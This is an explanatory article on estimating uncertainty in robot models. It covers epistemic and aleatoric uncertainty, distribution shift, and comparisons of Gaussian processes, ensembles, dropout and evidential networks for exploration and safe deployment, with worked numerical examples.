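# Uncertainty Estimation for Robot Exploration and Safe Deployment

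## What it means for a robot's model to lack data

Uncertainty estimation in robotics measures how much to trust a robot's predictions. For example, a rover on rough ground builds an elevation map from what its cameras see, but boulders hide part of the terrain. Its planner (the software that chooses a path) needs a height for every spot, so the mapping software fills in the hidden ground from the ground around it. A single map made this way may well show flat ground behind a boulder, and the rover drives on. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) uses this case to argue for many maps instead of one. Given the geography, a pit ten kilometres deep behind the boulder is unlikely, but flat ground and a pit two metres deep are both plausible. A set of maps that all fit the visible terrain would include some of each. A planner that checks its path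 against the whole set can detect that the path might end in a pit.

*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a four-wheeled vehicle driving off-road. Depth sensors measure only what lies along a clear line of sight, so several surfaces can fit the measured points equally well and still differ considerably in height and slope inside the blind spot. A planner that keeps only the most likely surface may predict a level ride where another surface that fits just as well would tilt the vehicle steeply. The size of the blind spot is a poor guide to the danger, because a large unseen area off to one side hardly matters, while a small one under a single wheel can change the tilt a lot. The robot therefore needs to estimate how the missing data could affect the particular action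 it is about to take.

### The learned parts of a robot

Robots predict more than terrain. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. A dynamics model predicts the robot's next state (such as its position, speed or joint angles) from its current state and the action it takes. A policy is the rule that picks the action. Engineers now often train all of these from data, and a robot can encounter situations for which any of them had little or no training data.

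Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, work through two imagined robots, a delivery drone and a household robot arm, which between them supply a failure of each part:

- **Perception.** Engineers train the drone's vision on images taken by day, and then the drone flies at night.
- **Dynamics model.** The drone's actuators slowly wear out, and a model learned on fresh ones becomes dangerously inaccurate.
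- **Policy.** The arm learns its policy in a laboratory and then goes to work in homes where the pots, pans and clothes differ from anything it handled there, so that it may drop and damage them.

A robot's own behavior can also take it outside the conditions its data cover, even if its surroundings stay the same. This happens if the drone gathers its data while flying slowly and carefully, and its operators then let it fly aggressively. The possible harm depends on the setting. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which deals with robots in chemistry laboratories, treats a policy's overconfidence in novel states as potentially catastrophic.

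Many recent robots use a world model, a dynamics model that compresses camera images into an internal (latent) state and predicts how that state changes. A robot can use any dynamics model to predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. An early error carries into every later prediction, so a long rollout can drift into states for which the model has no data.

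Errors in a model's predictions that would do little harm if nobody acted on them become dangerous when a policy is trained on those predictions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, so the training procedure searches for the actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this search can find and exploit the model's blind spots. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a car grips the road at any speed, training will push the policy towards the speeds at which the prediction is wrong.

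### Missing knowledge and plain chance

A rover's prediction can go wrong for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and it shrinks as the robot collects relevant data. If a boulder hides the ground behind it, for example, the rover may not know whether there is a pit there, but it can find out by looking from the other side. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more data does not remove it. A laser range finder that measures the distance to the same wall a hundred times gives slightly different answers. Ten thousand more readings would let the robot estimate the scatter more accurately but would not reduce it.

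A robot can respond to aleatoric uncertainty by leaving a wider margin or slowing down, but making a trip to gather more of the same readings won't reduce it. A trip to gather more data may help when the uncertainty is epistemic.

The line between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of data is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model. In practice, measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. For example, gusts appear as random jolts in the data from a drone with no wind sensor. Adding the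 sensor lets the dynamics model learn some of what had seemed random.

Researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the literature uses each word for several distinct mathematical quantities, and they think the two-way split is too simple to cover them all. They still accept the reason for the split, which is that someone deciding whether to gather more data needs to know whether the data would help.

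The word "relevant" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty because more data do not always reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a small case in which all the training data come from one setting, while a hidden fact affects only a second setting. A single observation in the second setting reveals the fact, but no amount of data from the first does. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The rover has the second kind, because more photographs of the front of the boulder would tell it nothing about the pit. The distinction matters more for robots than for most machine learning, because a robot often has to travel to collect data from elsewhere.

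### In and out of distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations that a model's training examples come from, including how common each one is. An input is in distribution if it resembles those examples and out of distribution if it doesn't. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter, where it meets snow. Engineers who plan for Boston can prepare the car for snow, but situations nobody thought of are harder to handle.

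Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed precise definition of "unlike." They do distinguish between kinds of shift, and one distinction matters for any warning system. When the drone flies at night, the images change but the right answer for each image does not; a tree is still a tree in the dark. When the actuators wear out, inputs such as speeds and commands may look entirely familiar, yet the drone responds differently. A monitor that only checks for strange inputs may catch the first problem but will tend to miss the second. According to Sinha and colleagues, most methods for measuring uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs apply only to the first.

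A model can also lack data without any distribution shift. A finite dataset may contain so few examples of a rare situation that the model predicts it badly, even though the situation belongs to the training distribution. So "out of distribution" and "high epistemic uncertainty" overlap heavily but are not the same.

A neural network's own confidence often does not fall in such places. A classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) gives each category a score, and the scores must add up to one. Rudner and Toner imagine a program that reads handwritten postcodes and is given a page with a squashed insect on it. The program has to spread its scores over the ten digits because it has no way to answer "none of the above". To add that answer, developers would need examples of everything that might fall under it, which they do not have.

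*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a deeper reason why one very common type of network can be confident where it lacks data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. An input that is scaled up further and further eventually stays in a single region. Each category's score then changes at a constant rate, and because these rates generally differ, the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing. The final step of the classifier turns that gap into a probability close to certainty, with no reduction for distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that this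 happens for almost every direction under a mild condition, and they note that rescaling the confidence afterwards does not fix it.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, though image classifiers may still have the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial remedy. It adds a specially constructed extra category to the classifier and proves that this category dominates the original ones as inputs move far from the training data. This guarantee may not help a robot trained on dry streets in San Francisco when it meets a snowy one in Boston, because the two may not be very far apart in this sense.

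If a dynamics model outputs only a predicted next state, its output doesn't show whether the prediction is supported by data. For example, a ReLU network trained to predict speed from throttle will eventually extrapolate in a straight line beyond its training data, but its output will still be a single speed. Engineers therefore need a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They often get one by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ.

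### One signal, two opposed uses

A good estimate of the rover's uncertainty will be high behind the boulder. Visiting that area would improve the map most, but avoiding it would be safer for the rover. Sinha and colleagues give both pieces of advice for robots in general. They suggest that a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, and that the inputs most worth labelling for further training are those on which the model is most uncertain.

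Existing methods use uncertainty in contradictory ways, as a penalty and as a reward. MOPO, described in *UBP2* (2026), lowers the reward in proportion to the dynamics model's epistemic uncertainty, which discourages rollouts that stray from the data. *SOMBRL* (2025) adds epistemic uncertainty to the reward, so the robot seeks it out. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards a driving policy for going where several learned models make different predictions about what will happen next. *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (2025) describes MapEx, an indoor system that predicts several plausible complete maps from a partial one and uses them to choose where to explore.

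Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not remove the conflict, because exploration would still send the robot to the places that safety requires it to avoid. A robot can sometimes escape this conflict by learning from a distance. For example, the rover may be able to look around the boulder without driving behind it. This works less well for dynamics than for terrain, since a vehicle that has never driven on ice will mostly have to drive on ice to learn how it behaves there.

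The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also does not measure danger. A rover may have almost no epistemic uncertainty about a cliff it has mapped in detail, but driving off the cliff would still be dangerous. The rover may be highly uncertain about an unfamiliar bird far away, but failing to recognise the bird is much less likely to cause a crash than missing a nearby tree.

Whether a robot should seek uncertainty or avoid it depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. In simulation a crash wastes some computing time, so a robot in training can seek uncertainty freely. Plan2Explore, described in *World Models* (2026), does this with a world model by rewarding a policy for reaching states where the members of an ensemble disagree. The resulting model adapts quickly to new tasks. A policy moved to a real robot no longer has this freedom, because its training data describe the simulator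 rather than the robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lists this transfer as a case for pessimism, along with learning from a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, penalizing a policy for leaving the data makes sense because the learner cannot collect new data to check its predictions.

Learning on hardware is risky because the robot needs new data and can damage itself or hurt someone while collecting them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot explore only in ways that satisfy its safety constraints under every one of several sampled dynamics models. *PlayWorld* (2026), a method for learning world models from a robot's unsupervised play, has the robot try a diverse range of behaviours rather than seek out situations where its model is uncertain. The paper found uncertainty-driven exploration attractive in theory but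 hard to run reliably on a real robot. The video model had to be updated constantly, which made the exploration signal drift and so complicated monitoring and safety.

A deployed robot should normally respond to high uncertainty with caution, because it is there to do a job, often near people. Safety filters and fallbacks are two ways to do this. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. The filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts leaving the region where the model is certain enough as a failure. A fallback is what the robot does when its model is too uncertain, such as slowing, stopping, turning back or asking a person. High uncertainty can still guide data collection, as it does in exploration, because the robot can record the inputs that caused it and engineers can train the model on them later.

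Caution alone does not make either device safe. A drone whose vision has become unreliable should perhaps land, but with limited sensing it might land on a busy road. A warning that sounds constantly in situations the robot could have handled is of little use.

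## Estimating how little a model knows

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, sorts methods for estimating a neural network's epistemic uncertainty into five families: Bayesian neural networks (which hold a probability distribution over the weights), Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, approximations of ensembles that need less computation, and methods that use only the last layer or a single pass. Gaussian processes, which need no neural network, show most clearly how estimated uncertainty can rise away from the training data.

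### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new input from the recorded values at similar inputs. The engineer first chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of one measurement reaches. Before it has any data, the process has a variance of 1 everywhere. Data then lower the variance near the recorded inputs:

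u(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹k(X, x)

X is the set of recorded inputs, K is the table of similarities between them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small allowance for measurement noise. With a single recorded input and λ = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at that input, 0.64 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away.

Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the robot has data, not on the measured outputs, so it comes close to a direct measure of missing data. Its accuracy depends on the kernel, though. If the length scale is too long, the variance will be low in places that the data do not cover.

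Computation time and memory both grow quickly with the data. The time to solve for the term with K grows with the cube of the number of records, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Partly for this reason, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) looked for alternatives in *DADEE*, where they compared estimators for a robot that must avoid obstacles. Memory grows with the square of the number of records. Their Gaussian process with 513 records took about one megabyte, the space needed for a 513 by 513 table of numbers. A robot that logs ten transitions a second collects 10,000 in under 17 minutes. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, still found the exact calculation practical at about that size.

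A sparse Gaussian process keeps only a small set of representative points. In Ataei and Dhiman's test, a tenth of the points gave the same accuracy and calibration as all of them. Prediction time fell from 0.042 to 0.015 seconds, though choosing the points raised training time from 0.5 to 2.7 seconds.

Large inputs are the other difficulty. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends plain Gaussian processes for smooth functions of up to 10 or 20 inputs. A wheeled robot's position, heading and speed fit within that limit, but a camera image does not. Two pictures of the same road can also differ in nearly every pixel when the light changes.

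### Ensembles and the variance decomposition

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the probabilistic version, which has been particularly successful for learning robot dynamics. Each member outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. Training minimizes

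(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²,

where y is the state that actually followed. A larger variance shrinks the first term, which penalizes misses, but it raises the second. The predicted variance therefore settles near the real scatter in the data.

Each member of the ensemble starts from different random weights. It also trains on its own bootstrap sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. These differences have little effect where records are dense, because every member has to fit much the same evidence, but the members can disagree where there are no records.

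The ensemble's overall prediction is the average of its members' distributions, and the variance of that average splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) describe this in *Position* as the most common split for numerical predictions. The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty.

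Suppose five models predict how far along a corridor a robot will be after its next move, in metres.

| Place | Members' means | Mean of variances (aleatoric) | Variance of means (epistemic) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 2.4, −0.4 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Familiar but noisy | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.004 | 1.044 |

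In the unfamiliar place, the five means have an average of 1.0 and differ from it by −0.8, 0.8, 0, 1.4 and −1.4. The squares of these differences add up to 5.2, and dividing by five gives a variance of 1.04.

The totals for the unfamiliar place and the noisy place are almost the same. A robot that used only the total would treat them alike, although only the unfamiliar place lacks data. Collecting more records should bring the five means together in the unfamiliar place but would change almost nothing in the noisy one.

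Implementations divide the sum of squares by different numbers, which matters when engineers set an alarm threshold on the score. Ataei and Dhiman divide by the number of members minus one, which would turn 1.04 into 1.30.

Ensembles for robot dynamics are usually small. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five, seven or ten networks and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten. It also found that ensembles cover unfamiliar inputs well in some examples but rarely match Gaussian processes in quality. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of networks, but prediction need not take much longer because a graphics processor can run several small networks at once.

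### The same split with entropy

Variance does not suit predictions about categories, such as whether the ground ahead is flat or a pit. Entropy does. For outcomes with probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. As Senanayake explains, entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The split becomes:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

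The average entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which member is right.

Two models might predict whether there is a pit behind a boulder. If both give a 50% chance, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, as does each model's own prediction, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are epistemic.

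The entropy version also works for numerical predictions. Mutual information equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's combined prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues list this as one way to score a dynamics ensemble. They also describe comparing members in pairs, which has an exact formula.

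Variance and entropy can rank places differently. Mutual information compares the spread of the members' means with the noise they predict, so the same spread gives a lower value where the predicted noise is high. With five equally weighted members, mutual information also cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, so near that limit, unfamiliar and very unfamiliar places get almost the same value.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

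Dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this when the trained network is in use. The robot passes the same input through the network perhaps 20 or 30 times, with different units off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

This method needs only one training run, but the repeated passes take time. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robots that predict their own waypoints, describes the delay as prohibitive for real-time robotics and says the same of ensembles. The dropout rate also affects the spread, so a poorly chosen rate can make the estimate too large or too small everywhere. Ataei and Dhiman also found that the estimate fluctuated, because a new random set of units drops out at every evaluation. They steadied it by using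 the same sets each time.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues training an already trained network with a large learning rate, which makes the weights move around the solution, and saves them at several points. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the saved weights and samples as many slightly different networks as needed. Because these networks are all near one solution, they can miss very different functions that would fit the data just as well. In Ataei and Dhiman's tests, SWAG was fast but, like dropout, sensitive to small changes in the input.

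The Laplace approximation also begins with one trained network. It measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The more slowly the loss rises, the less tightly the data constrain the weights, because other values would have fitted nearly as well. The method uses this curvature to define a Gaussian distribution over the weights, then calculates how much the prediction varies under that distribution.

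The full curvature table has an entry for every pair of weights. For Ataei and Dhiman's toy network, which had 361 weights, the table took up about half a megabyte. For a network with a million weights, it would take up about four terabytes. Engineers therefore often apply the method to the last layer only or simplify the table. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), for example, kept only the table's diagonal for a large image dataset because of limited resources. Ataei and Dhiman warn that such shortcuts reduce accuracy. They consider the full version unsuitable for a robot that keeps learning, since the robot would have to recalculate the table after every round of training.

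### DADEE and the case against dropout

Ataei and Dhiman first compared the methods on a curve with a known shape and known noise. They trained on two stretches of the curve and tested on the gap between them and the regions beyond them. Outside the training stretches, the calibration error (the mismatch between predicted and actual frequencies) was 0.152 for the Gaussian process, 0.196 for an anchored ensemble, 0.263 for Laplace, 0.474 for a plain ensemble of five, 0.510 for dropout and 0.511 for SWAG. Training an anchored ensemble penalizes weights for moving away from randomly drawn "anchor" values, which helps keep the members different where the data don't determine the predictions.

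Within the input ranges covered by training data, the spread of predictions from dropout and from the ensembles shrank towards zero as data accumulated, even though the noise remained. An epistemic estimate is supposed to shrink in this way. The paper counts the shrinkage as a failure of dropout to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but it is a failure only if an engineer uses the spread as the total uncertainty. The ensembles in this test also did not capture aleatoric uncertainty, because their members did not predict a variance.

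The paper's own method, DADEE, uses an anchored ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty and trains another network to predict the ensemble's squared errors on the training data. Adding the two estimates gave a calibration error of 0.080 outside the stretches covered by the training data.

The second test used a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot, which had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls while learning its own dynamics. The controller used the estimated uncertainty to choose actions whose estimated probability of meeting the safety conditions was at least the required level. Each method had 20 runs at each setting. The table gives the failure rate among steps where a safety condition was active.

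| Estimator | Required 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Error-predicting network alone | 0.217 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| DADEE | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Ignoring uncertainty gave a failure rate of 0.242, so every method helped. With dropout, raising the required safety level above 0.6 barely reduced failures further, while the anchored ensemble's failures fell roughly eightfold between 0.6 and 0.9. The anchored ensemble also did better than DADEE at 0.6 and 0.7, although the paper describes DADEE as the safest method. The differences between the two are small for 20 simulated runs without error bars. One control step took 0.41 seconds on a ten-core desktop computer, which would matter on a real robot because one moving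 at a metre per second would travel about 40 centimetres in that time.

Two other comparisons of dropout with ensembles gave different results. In a simulated robot-learning task, *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) replaced its ensemble with dropout and lost 28% in sample efficiency, though the robot eventually learned the task either way. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) got better results with dropout outside robotics, in predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. Its network learned the dropout rates during training instead of using a fixed one. The resulting uncertainty bands contained the true result in all five held-out simulations, and the method required one training run, compared with ten for the ensemble. Five simulations of a smooth, well-covered problem are weak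 evidence, but they suggest that some of dropout's poor record comes from fixed rates.

### Evidential networks and their critics

An evidential network learns to output its epistemic uncertainty without repeated passes. An evidential classifier outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each of K classes, and a common uncertainty score is K / (K + total evidence). With three types of terrain, no evidence gives a score of 1, while 27 units of evidence for grass and none for the other two give 3/30, or 0.1.

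No training example comes with a correct amount of evidence. A photograph of grass is labelled "grass", but the label doesn't indicate how unsure a model with this much data should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse the resulting problems in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Training may not settle on a unique answer, and the scores have only a relative meaning.

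*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) tested whether the epistemic uncertainty reported by evidential models shrinks with more relevant data, as it should. Models trained on larger datasets were more accurate, but their epistemic scores stayed almost constant, and a theorem in the paper predicts that the scores would stay constant even with infinite data. An engineer could not use such a score to decide when a robot has collected enough data.

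A separate flaw is that a network cannot learn from examples to which it assigns zero evidence, as Pandey and Yu (2023) show in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, vanishes for these examples. They may be the ones the network most needs to learn from. Pandey and Yu reduce the problem by adding a term to the training loss.

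Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical objections and defend it on practical grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, acknowledges proofs that the training loss favours a distribution concentrated at a single point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty. It adds a term that rewards spread, stops training early and treats the resulting uncertainty estimate as a useful proxy. *ELLIPSE* argues that a single pass provides the prediction and both kinds of uncertainty quickly enough to run on board a robot.

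A proxy would be good enough for an alarm if it ranked unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ordering for 17 estimators in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but generated the outputs from random functions of known types, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty at every point. The evidential network was among the two worst at ranking points by epistemic uncertainty. They also trained each estimator on chemical measurements of white wine and checked whether its epistemic score was higher for red wine. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the evidential network scored 0.48, while a simple distance from the training data scored 0.98. These were not robot tasks, but the results put the burden of proof on anyone who wants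 to use an evidential score as a robot's only warning.

### Distance in feature space

The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. An engineer can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features lie from them, which takes one pass and no second network. Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

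Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ is their covariance, which describes how widely they scatter in each direction. A given deviation counts for more in directions where the training data hardly vary. Other versions use the distance to the nearest stored example, or fit a density model and flag inputs with low density. Keller and colleagues apply the Gaussian process formula to the features of a trained robot policy.

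These methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. For example, a network that learned to steer on dry and wet roads may discard the visual detail that separates a wet road from an icy one, and no measure of distance between features can recover that detail.

Spectral normalization reduces the problem by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep different inputs apart in suitably built networks. Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight kinds of network. It improved the ranking of epistemic uncertainty for the four methods that compute their estimates from a single network's features, raising the correlation with the correct values by about 0.1. It made no difference to the quality of ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

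Distance-based estimates also miss familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. Red wine as a whole lies far from white wine, so nearly all the better methods detected it. Wizgall and colleagues then picked red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The Gaussian process's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.57, and the ensemble scored highest at 0.67. A classifier trained on both colours still separated these wines with a score of 0.95, so they did differ. A robot might face a similar problem if it had driven fast and carried heavy loads, but never both at once.

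Random network distillation, which is used in reinforcement learning to reward exploration, measures unfamiliarity without an explicit distance. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network trains to copy its outputs on the inputs the robot has met. The copying error is the unfamiliarity score, which should be small on familiar inputs and larger on others. The method takes little compute and works with images and very large datasets. However, the score has no physical unit, and it can be low on an unfamiliar input if the second network generalizes well there. Like any check on inputs alone, the method also cannot detect changes in the dynamics, such as those caused by worn actuators.

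### Recent comparisons on robot decisions

Ensembles are least practical for large robot policies such as vision-language-action policies, networks that convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) notes that computing demands and reliance on pretrained models prevent engineers from applying the usual methods directly.

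Keller and colleagues tested whether failure could be predicted from a single policy of this type, without comparing it to a second, on ten simulated household tasks with three random seeds. Their score, a Gaussian process variance on one policy's features, had a correlation of 0.77 with failure across tasks, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on disagreement between two policies. Scores based only on the entropy of the policy's language outputs were useless for predicting failure. Rating 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the single policy and 38.8 minutes with the pair.

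In the same study, a control that only counted the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than any of the estimators. An estimator could therefore do well on the test mostly by recognizing which tasks had training data. Within a task, where a robot has to decide whether a particular start is risky, the best estimator scored 0.61 at picking out failures and the ensemble scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. These scores were low partly because the same start often led to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

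An engineer could use the feature-based scores, but not total disagreement, to see which input was unfamiliar. When the researchers heavily reworded an instruction, the score for the instruction detected every case, while the scores for the two cameras stayed at chance.

In another setting, the choice of estimator hardly mattered. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studied robots that recognize a person's activity and then either act or defer to a fallback. It compared four scores computed from a classifier's output probabilities with two dropout scores and an ensemble of three. On a dataset where the classifier was right 63.5% of the time, every score led to the same decision as plain output entropy in at least 97.8% of cases. In a simple navigation simulation, the methods tested there had very similar collision rates. These results did not hold for activities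 absent from training, where detection was close to chance.

Differences between the two tasks plausibly explain the contrast with the Husky. Most mistakes in the activity test came from ambiguous examples of known activities, for which output probabilities are informative. The Husky's controller used the actual size of the variance to keep its distance from obstacles where its model had little data. A confidence score that takes little compute may be enough to catch ordinary misclassifications, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

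### When all the members are wrong together

A model's expected squared error is the sum of noise, the variance of its predictions across training runs, and its squared bias, where bias is the error that all the runs share. Ensemble disagreement can reveal only the variance, no matter how many members the ensemble has.

In the familiar corridor, the five models predict about 1.0 metre, with an epistemic variance of 0.004. If a faulty wheel sensor had distorted all the training records, the robot might actually end up at 1.6 metres. The squared error would then be 0.36, ninety times the epistemic variance. Bootstrapping cannot help, since every copy draws on the same faulty records. Models that share a design can also share its limitations. If their training favours smooth functions, all of them may smooth over the sudden change in grip at the edge of a carpet.

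Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with an ensemble trained on a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. Regularization, which most training includes to favor simple functions, kept every member from following the wiggles. Epistemic uncertainty stayed low although the predictions were wrong, and the members' predicted variances rose instead because training fitted each network's systematic error as noise. An engineer who trusted the split would conclude that the curve was noisy there and that more data would not help, when more data or a better model might well have fixed the error.

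The problem extends beyond this example. Nearly all the methods Wizgall and colleagues tested are designed to estimate the spread of plausible functions, and their estimates matched that spread better than they matched the total epistemic error, which includes shared bias. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a case where an ensemble's epistemic estimates were overconfident. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that their use of disagreement assumes the model has enough capacity and makes no systematic error where they rely on it.

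High disagreement is therefore good evidence that data are missing, but low disagreement is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right. Disagreement can even shrink during long rollouts as the predictions drift. Checking predictions against new records from the robot exposes shared errors where such records exist. The error-predicting network in DADEE does something similar, but it learns from training errors, so any fault in the training records also affects its estimates. Neither method helps far from all data, where the engineer has to rely on an independent source of knowledge, such as a physical model or a different sensor.

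### Choosing an estimator

The table is a starting point. The limits are rough, and the engineer needs to test each choice on situations deliberately kept out of the training data.

| Data | Input | Time budget | Try first | Test for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand records | Up to about 20 smoothly varying numbers | Moderate; use a sparse version if tight | Gaussian process | A length scale that is too long |
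| Tens of thousands of records or more | Positions, speeds, joint angles | Short, with a graphics processor | Probabilistic ensemble of 5 to 10 small networks | Errors that all members share |
| A large trained policy and its training data | Images and instructions | One pass | Gaussian process variance or Mahalanobis distance on features | Feature collapse; unfamiliar combinations |
| Enough for one network with dropout layers | Numbers or images | Room for 20 to 30 passes | Monte Carlo dropout, with learned rates if possible | Jumpy estimates; a spread that ignores noise |
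| A trained network that will not change in use | Numbers or images | Moderate | Laplace on the last layer, or SWAG if further training is possible | Overconfidence far from the data |
| A very large, growing stream | Images or numbers | Short | Random network distillation | Changed dynamics behind familiar inputs |
| Enough for one network, trained from scratch | Images or numbers | One pass, with no room for stored features | Evidential network, as a ranking only | Scores that do not fall as data are added |

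## Setting the threshold above which a model counts as lacking data

Before a robot can act on an uncertainty score, an engineer has to choose the score above which the model counts as lacking data. In the corridor example, the epistemic variance was 0.004 in a familiar place and 1.04 in an unfamiliar one, but a real robot will also produce many scores in between. The choice of threshold can matter a lot. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found that moving their calibrated threshold by 0.3 in either direction made their safety filter, UNISafe, worse at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

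### Ranking and calibration

A threshold on an uncertainty score is useful only if the score tends to be higher for bad predictions than for good ones. To test this, an engineer collects predictions with known outcomes, decides how large an error counts as bad, and tries every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bad predictions flagged at each threshold against the share of good ones flagged. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

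Suppose three bad predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four good ones have 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a bad prediction with a good one. The bad one has the higher score in ten of them, so the area is 10/12, or 0.83.

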